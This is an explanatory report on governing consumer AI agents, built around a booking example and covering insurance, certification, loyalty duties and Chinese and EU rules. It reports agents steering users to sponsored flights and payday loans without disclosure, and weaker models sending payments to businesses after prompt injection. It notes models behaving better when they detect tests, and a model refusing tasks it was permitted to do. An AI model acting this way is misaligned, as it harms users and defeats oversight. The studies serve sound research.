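An insurer sets a price by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size, then adding costs and profit. Suppose one booking in 10,000 goes wrong and costs 1,000 dollars. The expected loss is 10 cents a booking, and a provider that handles 100,000 bookings a month can expect about ten claims. But this method works only if the mistakes are unrelated. If an update makes the agent treat vouchers as refunds, 5,000 travellers might claim in the same week, for 5 million dollars.

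Insurers have little experience to tell them how likely that is. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports the startup Harbor's view that an agent may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and that some insurers now exclude AI from existing policies because they have no claims history. Others sell separate cover:

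- ElevenLabs has a policy that depends on its AIUC-1 certificate. It covers risks such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. The ElevenLabs announcement gives no price, payout limit or exclusions.
- Cowbell launched a liability policy for smaller firms' AI agents in November. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, describes it as cover for situations that fall outside standard cyber and general liability policies.
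- Harbor serves banks, insurers and other regulated companies. It makes an inventory of a company's agents, blocks decisions that break the company's rules, and insures the remaining risk. It measures an agent again whenever the model, tools or data change.
- Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover AI-specific problems such as underperforming models and false output, according to Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*.

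All of these are for businesses. Liability insurance pays when the insured company owes somebody money, so it makes it easier to collect on a successful claim but doesn't give anyone new grounds for a claim. If the provider's terms make the traveller pay for the wrong ticket, the provider's insurer owes her nothing either.

### What Canada and Singapore are preparing

Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, according to a study the Government of Canada cites in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The June 2026 strategy promises a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products. It devotes one sentence to the programme, leaving open who will run it, what a product must do to pass and whether agents will qualify. As of early December, the government doesn't appear to have launched it.

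The Standards Council of Canada already does a related job by checking the organisations that issue certificates. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Council accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, a consultancy called MHM Advisory. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles and risk controls, rather than any single tool. A travel company could therefore earn the certificate and still have an agent that sometimes buys the wrong fare. The Standards Council of Canada (2024) had noted interest in testing requirements for AI tools and products, which the new programme would need. The strategy also includes a promise to renew the Council's AI funding.

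Singapore's government has thought more about how to test agents. Teo (2026), in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, says that assurance needs tests, standards and independent assessors, and that testers should examine the steps an agent takes as well as its output. An agent booking the flight could pass a test of the result by finding the right ticket, even if it had first sent the traveller's passport number to five unfamiliar websites. The government is trying out agents in a controlled setting with Google before asking others to trust them, but Teo says work on standards is in its "very early days".

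### When the agent changes

An agent that one of these bodies approves may be different a week later. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists many possible changes, including a new model, prompt, tool or memory. An agent can also become unsuitable without changing, for example if a security control fails or the agent meets conditions that nobody tested.

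If an agent is tested quarterly, a change made at a random time goes untested for about six weeks on average. Harbor's approach of measuring again after every change is better, provided the assessor hears about the change. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) explains how a company could automate part of this. The company would list everything an agent depends on, define the minimum conditions for the agent to work, and check them on a schedule and after any relevant change. These checks would catch a broken tool or an outdated data source, but they aren't meant to prove that an open-ended agent always does the right thing.

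The paper on continuous authorisation goes further and ties an agent's powers to the current evidence about it. The agent's authority shrinks when that evidence no longer applies, and can grow again, up to the limit its principal set, when new tests restore confidence. After a model update, the booking agent might still search for fares but lose the power to pay until it passed the payment tests again. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly calls for certificates for particular tasks, with stricter tests for irreversible or costly actions, so that approval to compare products wouldn't include approval to buy them. Both ideas would make a certificate more useful to an airline, which could check whether it covered the action the agent was trying to take.

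Models can also detect tests, and may behave better in them than with customers. Assessors can therefore sample records of ordinary use, though someone then has to read what users bought and wrote. Publishing test methods lets outsiders judge them, but developers may train their agents to pass, so certifiers would need to keep some test cases secret.

### Who pays the assessor

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that outside assessors reduce conflicts of interest. In early trials, professionals could learn its proposed method and use it to find risks, but they had to adapt it considerably to each case. This leaves room for judgement, and an assessor who wants to be hired again may judge the client leniently.

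Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the US National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that leading AI developers have often paid the organisations that review them and hired away their staff. He wants the companies to disclose these arrangements and fund an independent nonprofit that would pay the evaluators. He also wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation that could certify evaluators and enforce standards. Pooling the companies' money would make an evaluator's next contract depend less on a favourable report, although the industry could still threaten to stop contributing.

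Nguyen says that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access and to let them publish their findings with only limited redactions. The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for external auditors to examine companies' internal controls. But a good report on OpenAI's internal controls would not show that Dots books the right flight.

### Small developers

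Riley admires OpenClaw because it showed that someone outside the big companies could build a valuable agent. An approved list would put the next such project at a disadvantage, since a new developer has no audit to show and may not be able to afford one. A shared registry costs less than separate reviews by every platform, which is much of its appeal to startups, but it also makes a single refusal more damaging. The Data Transfer Initiative has guidance on expiry, revocation and appeals, and points out that a user can still download her data and upload it to a rejected service herself. If a booking agent were rejected, however, she would have to book the flight herself, which is the work she wanted the agent to do.

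Money is also a difficulty for the registry. In W3C CCG's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-07-22* (2025), its funding model was still under development and was meant to cover the registry's costs without excluding small organisations. Developers can save money by building on a certified platform. ElevenLabs says its customers' agents start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements met, and that the property website Immobiliare.it needed under two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. This helps small firms, but it also gives them a reason to stay with ElevenLabs.

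### What governments should provide

Public money could help with both independence and access. However, Alan Chan, who led the earlier work on agent infrastructure, thinks companies will build most of what agents need. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, he reasons that people prefer agents they can control and that websites want to block harmful agents without losing customers, so companies can profit from meeting both demands.

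| Infrastructure | Will companies build it? | Government's role for now |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits, previews and undo functions | Probably, because users want them | Watch for defaults that favour the company |
| Identification, reputation systems and shared protocols | Probably, because agents are more useful with them | Watch for poor security, favouritism and lock-in |
| Checks of government-issued identity | Only with government help | Provide access to systems that verify official IDs |
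| Shared monitoring and emergency stops for widespread failures | Less reliably, because buyers rarely choose an agent for its effect on everyone else | Monitor, and prepare to do more |

If the monitoring found serious problems, governments could bring companies together to write standards, regulate the companies, or set up their own trusted institutions. Chan doesn't think the evidence justifies major intervention yet. He also warns that governments may lack the technical skill, and that people may avoid public systems for fear of surveillance.

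His argument is most convincing where customers can see what they are getting. They can easily notice a missing spending limit, but they can hardly tell a lax certifier from a strict one until something goes wrong. His examples from finance also show the risk of waiting. The United States standardised emergency stops for stock trading only after the 1987 crash, and created a council to watch for risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis.

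Chan proposes that consumer protection agencies test new agents as they come out. He classes this as monitoring, but it would also provide an assessor that agent companies don't pay. An agency could buy 50 refundable tickets through each popular agent and publish how many turned out to be refundable. If an agent got 5% of such purchases wrong, the agency would have a 92% chance of catching at least one mistake.

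## The view that an agent must be loyal to its user

A consumer agency that buys 50 refundable tickets through an agent will find out whether they are refundable, but it may not notice that some cost more than necessary. Suppose the Toronto traveller's agent finds two tickets to Singapore that meet her terms, one at 1,320 dollars and one at 1,450. Both journeys take the same time, and both airlines refund the full fare to her card. The agent buys the more expensive ticket because that airline pays the agent's provider a commission.

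A mandate check allows this because the more expensive ticket is under her $1,500 cap and meets all her other conditions. If the commission is 3%, the provider earns $43.50 and the traveller loses $130. She may never learn that the cheaper fare existed.

A traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest fare might get a 40-hour journey. People delegate partly to avoid writing down every preference, so the agent has to make some choices without instructions. Supporters of this view want it to make those choices in the user's favour, and call for a duty of loyalty that would make the provider responsible for ensuring that it does.

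Noam Kolt's law article *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which shares its title with Mohanty's working paper, describes the duty of loyalty that human agents owe. They may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use her confidential information for anyone else. These rules protect her from an agent who exploits a gap in her instructions. Kolt finds only limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But for-profit companies build the most advanced ones, and he sees no reason to expect single-minded loyalty to users by default.

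A provider can be disloyal to users without making its agent disobey anyone. It can instruct the model to favour partners, or show it only partners' fares, so that the model may choose honestly but from an incomplete list. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of Alexa for Shopping, an Amazon agent that draws on a customer's shopping history and can buy from other companies' websites. Customers don't learn how it weighs Amazon's products or advertisers against the alternatives. They would have trouble finding out if Amazon steered them, though this isn't evidence that it does.

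### Whether models follow the money

Experiments show that many models will favour a sponsor when the company running them suggests it. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Wu and colleagues. In the original study, most of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much as the alternative.

Maier and colleagues told each model that it was a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The options were a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. Two older OpenAI models averaged 53%.

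In another test, the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those trials they didn't make the sponsorship clear.

The highest rates came from a case with more at stake. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote certain payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and had a user describe money troubles. The open-weight models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The counts come from a keyword search, so they include a few replies that mentioned a lender only to warn against it.

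These results come from models that received a disloyal instruction, so they don't show how often real providers give one. The sample also leaves out the latest models from the largest companies. But about half the recommendations went to the sponsor even though the price gap was far larger than 130 dollars.

Users in these tests could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. A prompt of about 20 words reduced sponsored recommendations to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. The Toronto traveller could do the same if her agent shows her options before buying, but not if it buys alone and sends her a receipt. A table also can't help if the provider has left the cheaper airline out of the search.

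People often don't notice when they are being steered. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants chose e-books. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books made up 61.2% of choices through an AI interface and 22.4% through ordinary search, and most participants didn't detect the steering.

### What evidence would reveal the commission

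The traveller's receipt proves little, because the agent might have had a good reason to prefer the more expensive flight. A log of the fares the agent retrieved would show that it had found the $1,320 flight. The provider's instructions to the model and its contract with the airline would show a motive. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a choice regardless of what caused it.

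A better test repeats the request with only the commission changed. Liu's TourMart does this with simulated travellers. A language model playing a travel company writes each traveller a message to sell a trip that earns commission. A second model reads the message and rates how the trip would seem to that traveller, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a yes-or-no decision. Liu then repeats the decision with a plain factual description of the same trip.

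With one model as the reader, the sales message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points across 143 pairs, or 11 extra bookings. With another, it raised them by 3 points across 270 pairs. Eight travellers in that run accepted only after the sales message, and none accepted only after the factual one. If the choice of message made no difference, each of the eight would have been just as likely to accept only after the factual message, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. But Liu chose travellers who were close to a decision, so the effect on all customers would probably be smaller, and simulated travellers may not behave like real ones.

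A provider could run this test on its own agent before release. An outside tester can't turn off the commission, but could run a similar test if the provider had to publish which airlines pay it. The tester would send requests where an airline that pays commission and one that doesn't offer similar flights, and count how often the agent picks each. The airline that pays commission should be cheaper in half the requests. If the agent prefers that airline even when it is more expensive, and doesn't show the same preference for more expensive airlines that pay no commission, commission is the likely reason. The tester would also need to search for flights independently to catch a provider that hides fares from its own agent.

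### What loyalty would require, and of whom

Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. They call this an "agent fiduciary" framework, after the law on fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who must put somebody else's interests first. Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose the duty without a new statute, since users don't control these companies in the way that agency law requires. It would have at least four parts:

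- Companies must disclose commissions, referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- They must not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- They must get her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

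Kolt's proposals would rely more on the agent itself, which would have to tell its user about possible conflicts of interest and avoid disclosing information against her interests. He also adapts an idea from privacy law, a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent must explain how its actions promote the user's interests. In the flight example, the traveller would therefore not have to prove that a commission caused the purchase. Kolt wants both designers and regulators to adopt such rules, but admits that turning a legal duty into software is difficult.

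A company could also accept the duty voluntarily. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, proposes contracts that define loyal behaviour precisely enough to test, such as by promising that no undisclosed seller payment will influence a recommendation. In April 2026 he reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. The review predates Muse and Dots. Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm might otherwise endanger the secrecy of its clients' communications. This suggests AI companies could accept limited duties if customers insisted, but a law firm has much more bargaining power than someone booking a flight.

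Greenwood's work is part of *Loyal Agents*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project with the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports. The project plans to rate agents and test their loyalty in controlled environments. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a loyal agent as one that acts in ways its user can understand and expect, and that resists hidden kickbacks. Consumer Reports has also published a standard for AI in consumer finance, which covers whether a product is working for the customer or the company, and has discussed ways to create market pressure for loyal agents with the GliaNet Alliance, which runs a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries (*A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*).

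| Proposal | Who must act | What would change for the 1,450-dollar ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty (Smith and colleagues) | Congress, then developers and deployers | The provider would have to disclose the commission and could not let it decide the purchase |
| Presumption of disloyalty (Kolt) | Regulators and designers | The agent would have to justify choosing the dearer fare |
| Contract with testable promises (Greenwood) | Providers that volunteer | The traveller could claim that the provider had broken its contract |
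| Ratings and loyalty tests (Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports) | Independent testers | She could choose an agent with a better record |

The tests are at an early stage. Greenwood wrote 47 scenarios and ran them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to act as a fiduciary. In one, a user wants a television for under $800 and the agent would earn 3% on certain sales. The check for conflicts of interest applied to only three scenarios, and the model passed them all. A model that failed half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. An AI judge marked seven of the 40 consumer scenarios as failures, mostly because the model refused to do things it had permission to do. An agent that refuses too much may avoid conflicts of interest without being useful to its user.

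### Disclosing commissions or banning them

Disclosure is less burdensome and leaves the choice to the user. But Smith and colleagues argue that it works only if she has the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to. She may not even see the options her agent rejected. Liu makes a similar point about labels. A list of ten hotels can mark the sponsored ones, but when an agent reduces the list to one sentence of advice, there is no place for the label. Disclosure may still be worth requiring because testers need to know which airlines pay.

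A ban on all commissions would remove the conflict, but providers would have to replace the money, probably with subscriptions that some people couldn't afford. Smith and colleagues would ban harmful steering but leave commissions legal, so a provider could still earn 3% on a ticket that was the best choice. This is harder to enforce than a ban on all commissions, because somebody has to judge what the best choice was. If every airline paid the same flat fee, the provider would have no reason to prefer a more expensive ticket, though it would still earn more if the traveller flew than if she stayed at home.

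Smith and colleagues would begin with health care and finance, where many professionals already owe duties of loyalty. This makes political sense and focuses on the worst harms, but it could leave agents that book flights uncovered for years, even though the paper's own example of disloyalty is a travel agent that books a more expensive partner hotel.

They don't expect private lawsuits to be enough, even with a statute. Few people would sue over 130 dollars, and most would never know they had lost it. If a million travellers lost that much, the total would be 130 million dollars, so it makes more sense for a regulator to bring the case. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act, would have providers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and would bar agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. It was still a discussion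 draft in August.

### How agents shop when nobody pays them

An agent can also buy the wrong ticket even when no commission is involved. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product for a typical person.

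A product's position strongly affected how often the models chose it. All three models preferred the top row, but they favoured different columns. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and they still favoured certain positions when they received a plain data list with no images. An update to Gemini moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

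| Change to a product that agents chose 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents therefore discounted open advertising but gave great weight to the shop's own endorsement, which could be a problem if the shop sells endorsements or awards them to its own brands. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (Stöckl and Nitu, 2025) found that agents in travel-booking tests responded mainly to keywords and structured data such as prices, and did not ignore or systematically avoid advertisements.

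Sellers can also write product descriptions to appeal to agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of cases this did not significantly change the product's market share, but in the rest the share rose by as much as 23.6 percentage points. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examines a similar effect at an earlier step, when an agent chooses a tool based on the provider's description. A persuasive description of a fare-search tool could therefore influence a booking before the agent has seen any fares.

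*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which agents act for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses to order restaurant meals or hire contractors. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as U = V × F − P, where V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets all her needs and 0 if it doesn't. If a meal is worth $40 to her, buying it for $18 scores 22, while buying the wrong meal for $18 scores −18.

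Several models came close to the best possible total score for customers when they received only the three best matches. They did worse with ordinary search. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered the customers' total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

One reason may be that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. This also makes disloyalty harder to detect, since an agent might buy the 1,450-dollar ticket only because that airline replied first.

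### Whether people with weaker models get worse deals

Weaker models make more mistakes with money. When Allouah and colleagues offered models identical products, one of them 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 missed small discounts about 9% of the time. All of these models are now old, so we can infer little from these rates about today's best agents, but people on free or cheap plans may not get those.

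The gap was wider when Bansal and colleagues let some businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models to send every payment to the cheating business. Fake awards and reviews also swayed the smaller models. When no business cheated, though, one of those small models found better restaurant deals than GPT-4o, so a model's size or price is an imperfect guide to how well it serves its user.

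Neither experiment measured how much more a person pays when her weak agent haggles with a seller's strong one, so they support the worry about unequal bargaining only indirectly. A duty of loyalty would not solve unequal bargaining. An incompetent agent can lose the traveller as much money as a disloyal one, but a provider that gives its free users a cheap model may not be favouring any seller. Lawyers would treat theweak model as a question of care, meaning whether the provider did the job with reasonable skill.

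### What the agent learns about its user

To book the flight, the agent needs the traveller's dates, passport details and a way to pay. If it can also read her inbox, it may learn that she is going to her sister's wedding, can't change the dates and would probably pay more. Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to several services can infer illness, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for other tasks.

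The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom kept in similar form after Brexit, already restricts this. Under data minimisation, a company may use only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Under purpose limitation, it may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Finding the airline's confirmation email fits the purpose of managing a trip, but studying the inbox to estimate what the traveller would pay for the next trip does not.

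The difficulty is that a provider may state the purpose so broadly, such as "to help you with anything", that almost any message could be necessary. Smith and colleagues would instead limit an agent to the data and access needed for the particular instruction. This stricter rule would be somewhat less convenient for users, since an agent that had read old emails might already know that the traveller hates night flights.

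Companies often rely on consent, which under the GDPR must be specific, informed and freely given. A single button that covers bookings, advertising and model training is unlikely to meet that standard. Separate requests for each use are more likely to comply, but they add to the prompts that people already approve without reading.

The traveller also can't consent for other people. Her inbox contains a friend's address, a colleague's complaint and perhaps a cousin's diagnosis, and none of these people chose her agent. The GDPR exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal reasons, so she may read and sort her own mail, but the company that provides the agent isn't exempt. It needs its own legal basis for handling the friend's data, and the rules for health data are stricter. An agent that searched for the airline's messages and opened only those would avoid much of the problem.

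The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Smith and colleagues want one that covers the transfer of data as well as its collection, because agents mostly move information between services. For example, an agent might send a user's bank records to another company to apply for a loan.

### Hidden commissions under consumer law

European Union law bans practices that mislead consumers, including leaving out information they need to make a decision. It specifically bans paid placement in search results without clear disclosure. If the agent put the 1,450-dollar ticket at the top of the traveller's list because the airline had paid for that position, and did not clearly disclose the payment, the provider would probably be breaking the law.

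If the agent bought the ticket without showing her any search results, the provider could argue that the omission didn't affect any decision she made. But she decided to use this agent, and might not have if she had known about the commission. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Christoph Busch's broader concern that European consumer law relies on people reading disclosures, which they don't do when an agent buys for them.

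In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. This means the traveller doesn't have to sue over 130 dollars, provided somebody detects the pattern.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in the United States, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of ties that could affect a recommendation's credibility. Smith and colleagues think both should apply to agents, but find it unclear how the FTC will use them. The 2024 FTC actions they cite concerned companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. A hidden commission differs from those cases and is closer to the FTC's work on manipulative website design.

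### When loyalty conflicts with itself or with other people

A user's interests can conflict over time. Suppose the traveller tells her agent in January to help her save for a flat, then tells it late one night in March to book a weekend in Las Vegas. If the agent refuses, it overrules an adult about her own money, but if it books the trip without comment, it ignores a goal she set after more careful thought.

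Agency law favours the later instruction, since agents must follow lawful instructions. Smith and colleagues also limit the duty of loyalty to the task the user has delegated, which keeps providers from overseeing her whole life. Within that limit, the agent could mention the savings goal once and then book the trip. If she wants firmer protection, she can set a rule in advance that delays any booking over 500 dollars until the next morning. This compromise seems sensible, but it won't settle every case. Someone in financial distress who asks for a payday loan may need to hear about cheaper options more than once, and a provider that earns nothing from the loan can better judge when to repeat the reminder.

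Loyalty to one person can also harm others. An agent that sought only the best price for the traveller might claim a bereavement fare for a relative who hadn't died. Supporters reply that human fiduciaries work within the law too. A lawyer must be loyal to her client but may not forge evidence for him. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in work that The Regulatory Review summarises, propose "Law-Following AIs" for high-stakes settings, which would refuse illegal actions even when these would help their principals. Greenwood tests whether a company's agent follows the law when company policy conflicts with it. In one scenario, a customer asks for a refund on day 31, but the shop's policy allows 30 days and the law requires 60. GPT-4o mini passed all three scenarios of this type.

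The reply is convincing for fraud, but the law permits many things that cause harm when enough people do them. A loyal agent could reserve five refundable flights to Singapore, wait for prices to fall and cancel four. Few travellers would bother to do this by hand. If thousands of agents did it, planes would look full and then fly with empty seats, and people without agents would pay more. Airlines would probably respond by charging for cancellations, which would make refundable tickets harder for everyone to find.

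## The view that the state should set what agents may decide

Supporters of this view want governments to decide which choices an agent may make alone, which need its user's permission, and which a person must make. No single provider can, for example, stop agents from reserving five flights and cancelling four. If Meta barred Muse from making spare bookings, other agents would still make them, and Muse's users would pay more than everyone else. A law that covered every agent would remove that disadvantage.

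Supporters of this view start from the fact that a company pays for only part of the harm its agents cause. Suppose a safeguard would cost a provider 2 million dollars a year and prevent losses of 5 million, of which 4 million would fall on strangers who will never sue. Installing it would leave society 3 million dollars better off and the provider 1 million worse off, so a provider that considers only its own finances won't install it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a California working group, applies similar reasoning to insurance. A company that doesn't expect to be liable for a harm has no reason to insure against it, which makes it harder to rely on insurers to do the work of regulators.

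Some decisions also don't belong to the user alone. When a landlord lets an agent choose between tenants, the applicants haven't agreed to the arrangement. Other decisions lose their point if somebody else makes them, and the law already stops people from delegating some of these to another human, as when it forbids a learner from sending a friend to take their driving test.

Only a state can force an unwilling provider to follow rules. Singapore's framework, the AIUC-1 certificate and the protocols for mandates are all voluntary, and the least careful companies are the least likely to adopt them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, argued in a September letter to US Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They want the government to set the safety standards.

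### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, China issued its first national policy document devoted to agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued it with the country's economic planning commission and industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation.

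The regulators define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This covers both programs that schedule factory work and programs that shop for consumers. The Chinese text, which the China newsletter Sinocism prints beside its own translation, calls an agent *zhìnéngtǐ*, or "intelligent entity", rather than using the word for a representative.

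The sixth of the document's 38 points divides decisions into three classes. The regulators give no examples, so the examples below come from the Toronto booking.

- Some decisions are for the user only. A regulator might include the declaration on a visa form that everything in it is true.
- Others need the user's authorisation, as paying for the ticket might.
- The agent may take the rest autonomously, such as which fare site to search first.

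Users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed what they have authorised. A mandate could record what they authorised, and a log could show them what the agent did. It is less clear how much the final say helps after the agent has paid. The traveller can reject a draft booking, but once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, she can't undo the purchase unless somebody obliges the airline to take the ticket back.

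The translated text also doesn't specify who will set the boundaries between the classes. If regulators set them, every provider will face the same rule on payments. If each company sets them for its own product, the result will closely resemble Singapore's framework, which lets organisations choose their own checkpoints. An official from the Cyberspace Administration told reporters that work on permissions would guide product development, which is consistent with either approach.

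The eleventh point sets stricter oversight for sensitive sectors and key industries. The Cyberspace Administration and the sector's regulator will determine where companies in these areas may use agents, and can require companies to file details of their products, test them and recall faulty ones. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the government will rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The regulators don't list the sensitive sectors, but they support mandatory standards for health care, transport, media and public security. An agent that books flights could be treated as either sensitive or lower-risk, since it is an ordinary consumer product that deals with transport.

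The regulators' other proposals resemble those in the views already discussed. They want outside bodies to test agents and recognise one another's results, so that companies don't have to repeat tests. They want to explore registration platforms that give agents digital identities. They also want industry groups to run voluntary credit ratings that penalise companies for false advertising, inducing people to buy things and hiding defects. A provider that joined such a scheme might lose points for hiding its commission on the traveller's ticket.

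China's government is promoting agents as well as restraining them. The document lists 19 areas in which the government wants more of them, including courts and administrative approvals. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) mentions privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks, but also cites a national target of more than 70% adoption of new devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

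### Whether the Opinions bind companies

English accounts give different impressions of how binding the document is. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, calls it "implementation guidelines". The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry, *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development*, lists it as "adopted" on 8 May. Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing, testing and recalls, which makes the document sound like law.

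The text of the Opinions supports the weaker reading. It contains no start date or fines, and most of its points are instructions to officials to study, develop or encourage something. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, by comparison, have a start date and provide for penalties. The Opinions therefore set the government's direction from the day of their release, but a company can't violate them as it can the Interim Measures.

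Binding duties will have to come from elsewhere. Existing Chinese laws on personal data and cybersecurity already apply to agents, and the three bodies have promised supporting policies. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation in its plan for 2026. Until the new rules appear, the three classes are a plan for regulation, not evidence of how well it works.

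### How the European Union's AI Act reaches agents

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, before agents reached the mass market, and has no separate category for them. Its definition of an AI system covers machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy and whose decisions can influence physical or virtual environments, so it includes Muse and Dots. Their providers' obligations depend on the underlying model and on what people use the agent for.

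Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give certain information to companies that build on them. If a model could pose risks across the Union, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model could pose such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties apply whether or not the model is used in an agent.

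The stricter rules on use cover a list of high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. They apply to an agent that sorts CVs for an employer but not to one that books flights, even if both run on the same model.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. This goes further than merely requiring a person's approval, but awareness may not be enough. A warning might not have helped the testers much when they let through most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

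Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, and less time for deaths and the most disruptive events. A single wasted fare would not count as a serious incident, and the provider would not have to report even thousands of them if the agent wasn't a high-risk system.

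The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed purposes and August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, an employer could have used Dots to sort applicants for a year after its European launch before Article 14 applied. A company should check the amended text before relying on any of these dates.

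Critics argue that the law doesn't fit agents because it classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended. A consumer agent has no single purpose. It may book a flight one day and rank job applicants for its user's business the next. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) introduces a discussion of whether the law has enough safeguards and whether regulators have the resources to enforce them.

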